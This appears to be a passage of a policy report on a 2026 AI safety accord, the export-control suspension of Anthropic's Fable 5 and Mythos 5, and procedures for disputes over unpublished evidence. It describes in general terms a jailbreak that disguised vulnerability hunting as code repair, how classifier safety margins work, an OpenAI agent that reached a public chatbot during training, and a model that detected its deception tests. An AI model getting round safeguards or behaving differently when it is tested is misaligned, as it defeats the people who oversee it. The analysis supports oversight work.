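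- By December 31, 2026, they will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The order of these steps is awkward because an auditor who starts work in early January may have no agreed standards to check the company against. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own. If each writes its own, a company could pass its audit by promising very little.

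The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. A company that misses the December deadline faces criticism and perhaps the president's displeasure. Companies have promised to fix their monitoring if their auditors find that it doesn't work, but the accord doesn't let auditors stop a release. The four layers also don't require companies to show the auditor's report to the government or the public.

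The company also chooses its own auditor and will presumably pay it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law requires listed companies to have audits, and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly. An AI company unhappy with a strict auditor could hire a more lenient one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method, so outsiders would find it hard to notice the difference.

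The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began when the group was announced on October 4, the report is due around February 1, 2027, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines. The report would be a natural place to record which companies met their deadlines.

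### What an auditor would have to see

The accord calls for the auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). To do this, the auditor first needs to know what the company intended. For a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, the auditor needs to see the standard the company set and proof that the company set it before the results came in. Otherwise, the company could change the standard until the model passed.

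The auditor would also need the full internal report on the safeguards, the results of both failed and successful tests, and the advice the company's leaders received. If OpenAI's safety group recommended a delay and the leadership released the model anyway, a public summary might not include this.

An auditor can't establish that an alarm works just by reading documents. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint. An auditor should ask who received the alert and why stopping the run took so long. She could also plant harmless violations without telling the staff on duty and measure how quickly they respond.

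Reviewing a model takes time. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It found little misbehaviour but didn't consider this strong evidence that the model was safe, because the testing period was short and Astra often showed that it had detected the test. An auditor with similar access would probably have to be just as cautious.

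Finally, the auditor should see what government testers told the company and how the company responded. She could then check whether the company had answered each finding before the release, which no outsider can do for Astra today. Findings from American government testers may be classified, so at least one member of the audit team would need a security clearance.

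## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Most of the public record comes from Anthropic and from unnamed people on both sides. The Commerce Department's account consists of a few letters and short statements, plus one official's testimony to Congress.

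### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those hours the government contributed.

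Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* also cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government had not objected. Neither side appears to have published these notices, so outsiders can't tell how much officials knew about the model. The officials' silence also didn't amount to approval, because Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 only a week earlier and its review procedure did not exist yet.

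On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing its researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, but Axios does not name them or describe what they said. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

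An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic left them online.

At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

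### How the models came back

On Saturday David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote on X that officials had imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter calling on the administration to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computer systems, while attackers could use other models.

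Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials to negotiate. Chief executive Dario Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the technology, because they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. It was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy them.

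The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. The word "approve" was surprising because no law had required Anthropic to get approval before the launch, and the government's own review scheme is voluntary.

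Officials also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have access.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals stopped the service for everyone

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. The law firm Steptoe explained that, under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an Ohio company that shows a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer in its own office may need the same licence as it would to send the design to Brazil. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

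Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is but doesn't show citizenship or immigration status. If a Canadian on a student visa had shared an apartment in Chicago with an American, the order would have barred only the Canadian from using Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't have told which of them was typing.

Business customers were an even harder problem. Many build Claude into their own software, which sends requests to Anthropic automatically, so Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee asked the question. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might have to stop foreign staff from reaching a controlled model even indirectly, such as through a sales tool that passes on their questions.

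The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic did not have time in one evening to apply for licences or build a system for checking passports, though it might have been able to keep serving a few American customers whose staff it could verify. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) noted that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A total shutdown made the order's effects obvious to every customer, but Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk by guessing at its users' nationalities.

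Lutnick avoided most of this problem in his letter of June 26, which removed the licence requirement for the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. If the Commerce Department had included a similar list in its first letter, many defenders could probably have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

### What lawyers said of the legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had not previously used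 one to cover all foreign nationals.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the department cited. One restricts exports for military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. That is an odd basis for barring civilians of other nationalities, such as Danes, and the department did not say which military-intelligence uses concerned it. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which seems a more natural fit.

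It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. In 2016 the department's export-control bureau said potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay argues that if using Fable 5 isn't a release either, the department had no authority to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using it.

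The government could reply that a foreign company might ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it by distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also considered the argument that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This argument fits a jailbreak better, but it justifies a ban on all use only if the safeguards cannot block dangerous answers, which was in dispute. He found the government's authority plausible overall. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its supporters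 thought existing law did not cover it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the order.

The department did not need other agencies to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters, unlike export licences, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). This let the department issue the order quickly, but it also gave fewer people a chance to notice its problems.

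### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. The fullest independent description comes from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, a vulnerability-disclosure specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the report. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers presented the work as routine repair and so got Fable 5 to find flaws that it had refused to look for.

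Moussouris says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. They then turned the model's output into test scripts through several manual steps. She told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. In her view, the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, and no fix could prevent such work without making the model worse at repairing software.

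She is well qualified to judge. She helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The colleagues who signed the open letter knew the field well but relied on other people's descriptions of the evidence.

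Some of Moussouris's points are weaker than they first appear. Testers often use known flaws because they can check the model's answers, and a model that finds those may find unknown ones too. The request had a defensive purpose, but Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same method to look for a way in, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Moussouris answers that defenders gain more from this ability than attackers do. That may be true, but it is a judgement about benefits and harms that the Amazon report alone can't prove.

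The administration's known response to her was political. An unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic may have worsened relations by involving her. No official appears to have publicly disputed her technical description.

### The verbal evidence and the written report

Anthropic's best-known complaint is that the government gave it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. In the same statement, the company said it had read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and had seen a demonstration of the technique. The complaint is therefore about the lack of a written case from the government, since Anthropic knew about the technique.

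It isn't clear how or when Anthropic got the report. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Moussouris wrote that nobody had expected an export control when Anthropic shared the paper with her, which suggests the company had it before the letter arrived.

A written case would still have been useful, because Anthropic could only guess that the Amazon report was the government's whole case. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had also acted on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic could have rebutted the entire Amazon report without addressing one of the government's reasons.

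The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its users already had the cyber capabilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. But the claim about China comes from anonymous sources, and the government has not confirmed it.

Anthropic's first public description of the evidence was also incomplete. On June 12 it wrote that it had seen the technique identify a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic considers the exploit trivial, but working exploit code probably alarmed officials more than a list of known vulnerabilities would have.

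### The two accounts of June 12

The two sides disagree about what happened on the day itself.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic and its sources | The administration and its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for | Withdrawal of both models within 90 minutes | A fix for the jailbreak, or withdrawal of Fable 5 |
| What the jailbreak unlocked | Minor findings that other models can also produce | The "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Sacks |
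| Why Anthropic did not withdraw the models | The evidence did not justify it | It put its product before safety and was "overly confident" |

Sacks said his post was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. He may have understood the officials correctly, but he was also defending an administration he had served in.

The two versions of the request may describe the same conversation. Anthropic needed up to two and a half weeks to fix the model, so an order to do so within 90 minutes would in practice have been an order to withdraw it. If officials gave the company all morning, as one of them said, it had more warning than its own source suggests, but still only hours.

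A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This claim cannot be checked, but a weekend's pause would probably have been less disruptive than what followed. Anthropic had reasons to resist. It believed the finding was trivial, and a company that withdraws a product over a trivial finding can expect to face the same demand again. It had also recently filed for a stock-market listing, so it had a financial interest in keeping the product on sale and playing down the flaw.

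Kessler gave the main on-record explanation when he testified in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks". He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

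S&P Global's account of the hearing doesn't establish whether CAISI examined the jailbreak before the letter went out. Amazon called on Thursday evening and the letter arrived late on Friday afternoon, so CAISI had less than a day to run new tests. CAISI may have relied on earlier tests of the model, but it has published nothing about them.

CAISI's opinion is known only through Anthropic, which says that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, whose own office for assessing models thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered inadequate. But a safeguard can be very strong overall and still have one serious hole, and the quoted words don't show what CAISI thought of the Amazon technique.

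Amazon has said even less. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. The company later helped Anthropic review the evidence, but it doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it agrees that the bypass was minor.

### Anthropic's tests of the same technique

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models Anthropic lists, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

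If these results are right, an attacker could have got the exploit from a model already on the market, so the report did not show that the jailbreak made anyone meaningfully more capable. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

However, Anthropic did not give success rates or say how many attempts each model had, so the weaker models may have needed far more tries. It also did not say whether the weaker models got the same prompts as Fable 5 or were given hints about where to look.

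The choice of flaws also limits what the tests can show. If a flaw is public, a model may have read about it during training, and a planted flaw may be easy to spot. Strong and weak models would then do equally well. Anthropic showed that Fable 5 did nothing special in the Amazon report, but its tests do not show what the model would have done if someone had used the same technique on a bank's unfamiliar code.

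Anthropic says its new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the specific technique in the report, but that figure does not cover every variation an attacker might try. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders. The classifier's extra false alarms during ordinary programming partly support her prediction, although Anthropic hopes to reduce them.

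### Why Anthropic considers the bypass minor

Anthropic's argument depends on what it calls a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests and many that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the refusals would annoy users.

In a simplified example, the classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 70 or more. If Anthropic blocks everything from 70 upwards, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 10 points will let some harmful requests through. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same disguise lets through only harmless requests that would otherwise score between 40 and 50. An attacker would then have to lower a harmful request's score by more than 30 points to get it through. However, the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score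 between 40 and 70.

In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers only unblocked something within this margin, which the company had blocked out of caution, and did not reach the abilities that make Mythos dangerous, such as finding several flaws and combining them into a complete attack. By this reasoning, a developer with a wide margin should expect more reports of successful jailbreaks than a careless competitor, because it blocks more harmless requests that people can then unblock. It would be unfortunate if governments punished the developer for those extra reports.

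But Anthropic also decides where the margin ends. It separates probably harmless requests from ambiguous ones, which could serve either attack or defence, and gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write exploit code. Anthropic still counts a jailbreak as minor if it sometimes leads to ambiguous behaviour. A stricter assessor could reasonably call this one a narrow harmful jailbreak, although Anthropic says those are also typically of low to moderate severity.

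The margin also doesn't show how dangerous a request a technique can get through. In the simplified example, officials who see a request with a true score of 45 get through don't know whether the disguise lowers the apparent score by 10 points or 40. They would have to try it on more dangerous requests to find out.

### The case for the government's caution

On June 12, officials knew that a public model was built on one of the most capable hacking systems, and that researchers at a large and credible company had got past its safeguards within three days of launch. They did not know how far the technique would go. Anthropic had spent two months warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without strong protections, so officials could reasonably want more than the company's assurance that the breach wasn't serious.

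Wrongly suspending Fable 5 also risked less harm than wrongly leaving it online. If the government suspended it by mistake, customers would lose a useful tool for a few weeks and Anthropic would lose money. If the government left it online by mistake, attackers might break into hospitals or power companies, and withdrawing the model later could not undo that. An export lawyer makes a similar argument in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, saying that the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

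Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, also agreed with the administration, saying on television that he found it "very concerning" how far the models could reach into government and banking systems, according to Steptoe.

This is a good argument for a short pause while experts test the technique, but a less convincing defence of the order the government issued. Comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 on the same flaws should have taken days at most, yet Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. By that standard, officials needed evidence that the jailbreak unlocked capabilities those models lacked, and they have not published any.

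A wrongful suspension also harms security. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers could keep using other tools. Developers may also decide it is safer to remove useful defensive features or to tell the government less about their models' weaknesses.

Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the order, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it vindicated the Pentagon's earlier decision. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the blacklisting. Hegseth's remarks made it harder for the government to present the order as purely technical, though they don't prove that Lutnick shared his motives.

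### The commitments and what has happened since

Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security risks, tell the government when it sees malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

Anthropic's own list, which it published the same day, is longer and has four parts:

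- **Early access.** When a model significantly advances capabilities that matter to national security, the government will get expanded access to the model and its safeguards before the broad release.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will send it threat reports before publishing them.
- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
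- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

The computing power Anthropic promised could help CAISI, which has a small budget, but it makes the testers more dependent on a company they test. Anthropic did not say how much it would provide. Anthropic also decides which jailbreaks are "significant", so by its own standards it might not have had to report the one Amazon found.

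Anthropic has shown some public signs of following through. It opened the HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks and published a draft of its severity scale. It also commented on the government's review framework in the summer and signed the White House Accord in September. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised the company's cooperation.

The other promises are much harder to check because early access, warnings about jailbreaks and help with computing power all happen in private, and neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a record of them. The White House asked Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had tested them, which suggests that the government now expects early access. The request doesn't show how long American officials get to test the models or whether Anthropic's staff work beside them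 as promised.

The Commerce Department could presumably send another is-informed letter if it thought Anthropic had broken its word. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order. In its June 30 post, Anthropic had argued for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, with a lasting and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

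## Settling disputes over spoken, classified or unpublished evidence

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no written case in June 2026, so the company could not tell which evidence it had to answer. Similar disputes are likely because both sides often have good reasons to withhold evidence.

### Why each side withholds evidence

Urgency is the simplest reason for giving evidence orally. It justifies starting with a phone call, but a written account should follow within a day or so.

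Evidence can stay classified for decades. Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss a jailbreak prompt. If it shows those messages to the developer, the hackers may learn that their messages are being intercepted. But the prompt works for anyone who types it, so the agency could often share only the prompt and keep the intercept secret.

Officials and developers may also fear spreading a dangerous technique. That fear is reasonable until there is a fix. Fixing a filter on a developer's own servers can take days, but fixing an encryption method built into millions of devices can take years.

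Evidence sometimes belongs to a third party, such as a bank that reports an attack on its network. The bank may not want its competitors to hear about the attack, but it might agree to let the developer see the technical details if an official asked. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as the design of their filters. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a document from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a government tester who has promised confidentiality.

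Each of these reasons for withholding evidence usually covers only part of it. People also withhold evidence because it is weak, and to outsiders this looks the same as withholding it because it is sensitive. It therefore helps to ask which reason applies, which part of the evidence it covers and when it will stop applying.

### Who has seen the evidence

The right remedy depends on who is missing the evidence.

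| Situation | Example from 2026 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The other side has not seen it | The reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic says officials did not raise in their talks about the jailbreak | Showing it to that side, through staff with security clearances if necessary |
| The other side has seen it but may not discuss it | Cloudflare's briefing on weaknesses in encryption | Permission to say certain things in public |
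| Both sides have seen it, but the public has not | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | A neutral reviewer, or a date for publication |

In December, Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of internet traffic, knew more than it could tell its customers. The NSA had just warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption. "Yes, we were briefed on something," Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on social media, as quoted in La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He called it "a big deal" and said he couldn't give all the details yet. His customers needed him to be free to explain the evidence, so showing him more of it would not have helped them. They also had some reason to discount his alarm, because Cloudflare sells security services.

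A single dispute can involve more than one of these situations. In June, for example, a copy of the government's assessment would have helped Anthropic but not the public.

### How far a spoken report should move an official

Suppose an official hears by phone that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards and that the result is alarming. To illustrate the reasoning with invented figures, suppose also that 5% of 1,000 bypasses are severe. Officials receive an alarming call about 90% of the severe ones and 30% of the minor ones, because callers sometimes overreact.

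The official would get 45 calls about severe bypasses and 285 about minor ones, so the chance that any one call concerns a severe bypass is 45 in 330, or about 14%. That is nearly triple the official's earlier estimate, but the bypass is still much more likely to be minor.

Now suppose testers try to replicate the finding with a test that comes out positive for 95% of severe bypasses and 5% of minor ones.

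| What the official knows | Severe cases | Minor cases | Chance that it is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has found a bypass | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| An alarming call has come in | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| The call, then a positive replication | 43 | 14 | 75% |
| The call, then a negative replication | 2 | 271 | Under 1% |

The replication is far stronger evidence of a serious bypass than the call, because a minor bypass rarely tests positive. This is true only if the replication tests severity. If the testers only confirm that the prompt gets past the filter, nearly every bypass will test positive and they will learn very little about the danger.

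The result also depends on the starting figure. If 20% of bypasses are severe, the call alone raises the chance that this one is severe to 43%, and a positive replication raises it to 93%. If only 1% are severe, the same evidence raises the chance to 3% and then 37%. Officials and developers may disagree about a finding because they disagree about how dangerous a typical bypass is, and more detail about this one may not settle that.

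Several calls can also mislead an official if the callers are repeating the same report. At least five other companies contacted officials after Amazon did in June. If all six had tested a bypass independently, with the error rates above, their reports would raise the chance that it was severe from 5% to about 97%. But the chance would stay at 14% if five were only repeating what they had heard from the sixth. The public record doesn't show which case was closer to the truth, and an official taking urgent calls on a Thursday night could easily fail to ask whether each caller had run its own test.

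### Whether to pause while someone checks

An official who puts the probability at 14% may still be right to ask for a pause. Suppose that taking the model offline for three days would cost its developer and customers $20 million, including the harm to defenders who lose a useful tool. Suppose also that leaving a severe bypass open for those three days would cause $200 million of damage on average, after allowing for the chance that no attacker finds the technique in time.

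At 14%, the expected damage from leaving the model online is about $27 million, so the pause is worth its cost. If the average damage were $100 million, the expected damage would be about $14 million, and testing the bypass with the model still running would be better. A pause at this stage makes sense if a severe bypass would do at least seven times as much damage as the pause.

The model should come back online if the replication doesn't reproduce the finding, because the expected damage then falls to under $2 million. If the replication does reproduce it, the expected damage rises to $150 million, and the model should stay offline until the developer has a fix.

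If nobody runs the test, the official's estimate stays at 14%, and the same calculation justifies another three-day pause, then another. The model could be offline for weeks even though the bypass is probably minor. With a test, about 83% of these pauses would end after three days. The case for pausing on weak evidence therefore depends heavily on someone using the time to get better evidence.

A complete shutdown is also often unnecessary. A developer could set its classifier to block more requests for a few days, or turn off one function, which would annoy some customers but cost much less. Since most alarming calls concern minor bypasses, officials shouldn't treat a developer that agrees to pause as having admitted a fault. If they did, the next developer would be more likely to refuse to pause.

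### Written summaries and joint tests

The easiest remedy is a written summary within a fixed time, such as 24 hours after the call. It should state what officials believe the model did, what they are withholding and why, and how many people have seen the behaviour themselves. That number would show whether six worried callers had each seen the behaviour or were all repeating one person's observation. The government's review framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it sets such a deadline.

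An official can meet the deadline with a written summary that is too vague for a developer to answer, such as "Credible evidence indicates a serious risk." The rule would work better if a measure lapsed when the summary was missing or too vague to test, although someone other than the summary's writer would have to judge whether it was too vague.

If the summary is adequate, the two sides can run the test together. They should agree beforehand on the conditions and what result would count as severe, so that neither can choose a comparison that suits it. Anthropic's tests of other models in June would have been more persuasive if CAISI had helped design them.

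Three days may be enough to check a jailbreak, but some findings take much longer. Anthropic said in July that Claude had taken about a week to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard method of encryption. Two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that the attack was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Replication also can't settle every kind of claim. For example, testing Fable 5 could not have shown whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

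### Cleared staff and neutral reviewers

When a claim rests on classified evidence, the government can show that evidence to employees of the developer who have security clearances. Those employees can then say whether the company's logs are consistent with the claim. But they can't repeat what they read to colleagues without clearances, even if those colleagues are the engineers who could fix the problem. They also need the government's approval to keep their clearances, which may make them reluctant to call its evidence weak. Small developers may have no cleared staff at all.

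Intelligence agencies sometimes share classified findings in a two-part report, with the secret material above a line and a version below it that the reader may pass on. The lower part might read, "Someone is using this prompt against your model," without explaining how the agency knows. That would be enough for the developer to start a repair, but not to judge whether the government was right to act.

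A neutral reviewer can help when both sides have the evidence and disagree, or when the public has no way to judge either side. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as assessors could fill this role. The federation sees the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a developer in a dispute with one of those agencies could object to the centres because of those relationships.

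The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 specialists, many of them well-known academics, who take part as individuals and not on behalf of their employers. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic gave several members its mathematical results on one type of encryption, and the group published its assessment two weeks later. Such a group can work quickly and openly when the evidence is unclassified and the developer is willing to share it, but it cannot compel a developer or an agency to provide evidence.

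### Expiry and appeal

An interim measure should end on a set date unless officials produce new evidence. The official who wants to extend it then has to make the case again, whereas under an open-ended order the developer has to persuade someone to lift it. Officials could abuse the end date by renewing the measure every week with the same evidence, and a developer could abuse it by delaying the joint test until the measure expired. To prevent this, the rules could forbid renewal without new evidence and pause the countdown while a developer refuses to cooperate.

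A developer should also be able to appeal to someone who did not issue the order. Appeals are slow, and secret evidence puts the developer at a disadvantage. An American judge can read classified material in private, but the company's lawyers then have to argue against evidence they haven't seen. In some national-security cases, Britain appoints special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission, so they may not learn that a damning detail has an innocent explanation.

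### What *Ralls v. CFIUS* requires

American courts have considered what the government owes a company that it orders to act for national-security reasons. In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon, in or near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, objected to the deal. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies, citing "credible evidence" that its owners might threaten national security. The government did not show Ralls the evidence.

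In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process, the fair procedure the Constitution requires. The court said Ralls was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls had already been able to send CFIUS documents and answer its questions, but the court did not think this was enough, because a company can't address the government's concerns if it doesn't know what they are.

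By the same reasoning, a court might have ordered the Commerce Department to give Anthropic any unclassified analysis the department had relied on in June, though the comparison has several weaknesses.

- **Property.** Ralls had completed its purchase and then had to sell what it owned. Anthropic kept its models and lost the freedom to supply them to certain people. The Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could reply that the order also disrupted its contracts with customers inside the United States.
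- **The law on export controls.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. The *Ralls* court allowed a constitutional claim despite a law that barred review of the president's decision, so a developer could argue for the same exception.
- **Emergencies.** Courts often let the government act first and hear the affected party later when waiting would be dangerous. Officials would probably say that a jailbreak of a public model is more urgent than a wind farm.
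- **Classified evidence.** The ruling gives a company no right to see it. If the suspicion about China came from intelligence, *Ralls* would not have helped Anthropic to answer it.

The courts are also too slow for most disputes of this kind. Ralls waited almost 22 months for its ruling and settled with the government in 2015, while the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. *Ralls* is probably most useful as a model for a written procedure that gives developers the unclassified evidence within a day or two, without a lawsuit. The ruling covers only the company that receives the order, so it gives the public no access to the evidence.

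### When the developer has the unpublished evidence

Developers ask the public to trust unpublished evidence too. One example is the phrase "extraordinarily strong", which Anthropic attributes to CAISI's researchers.

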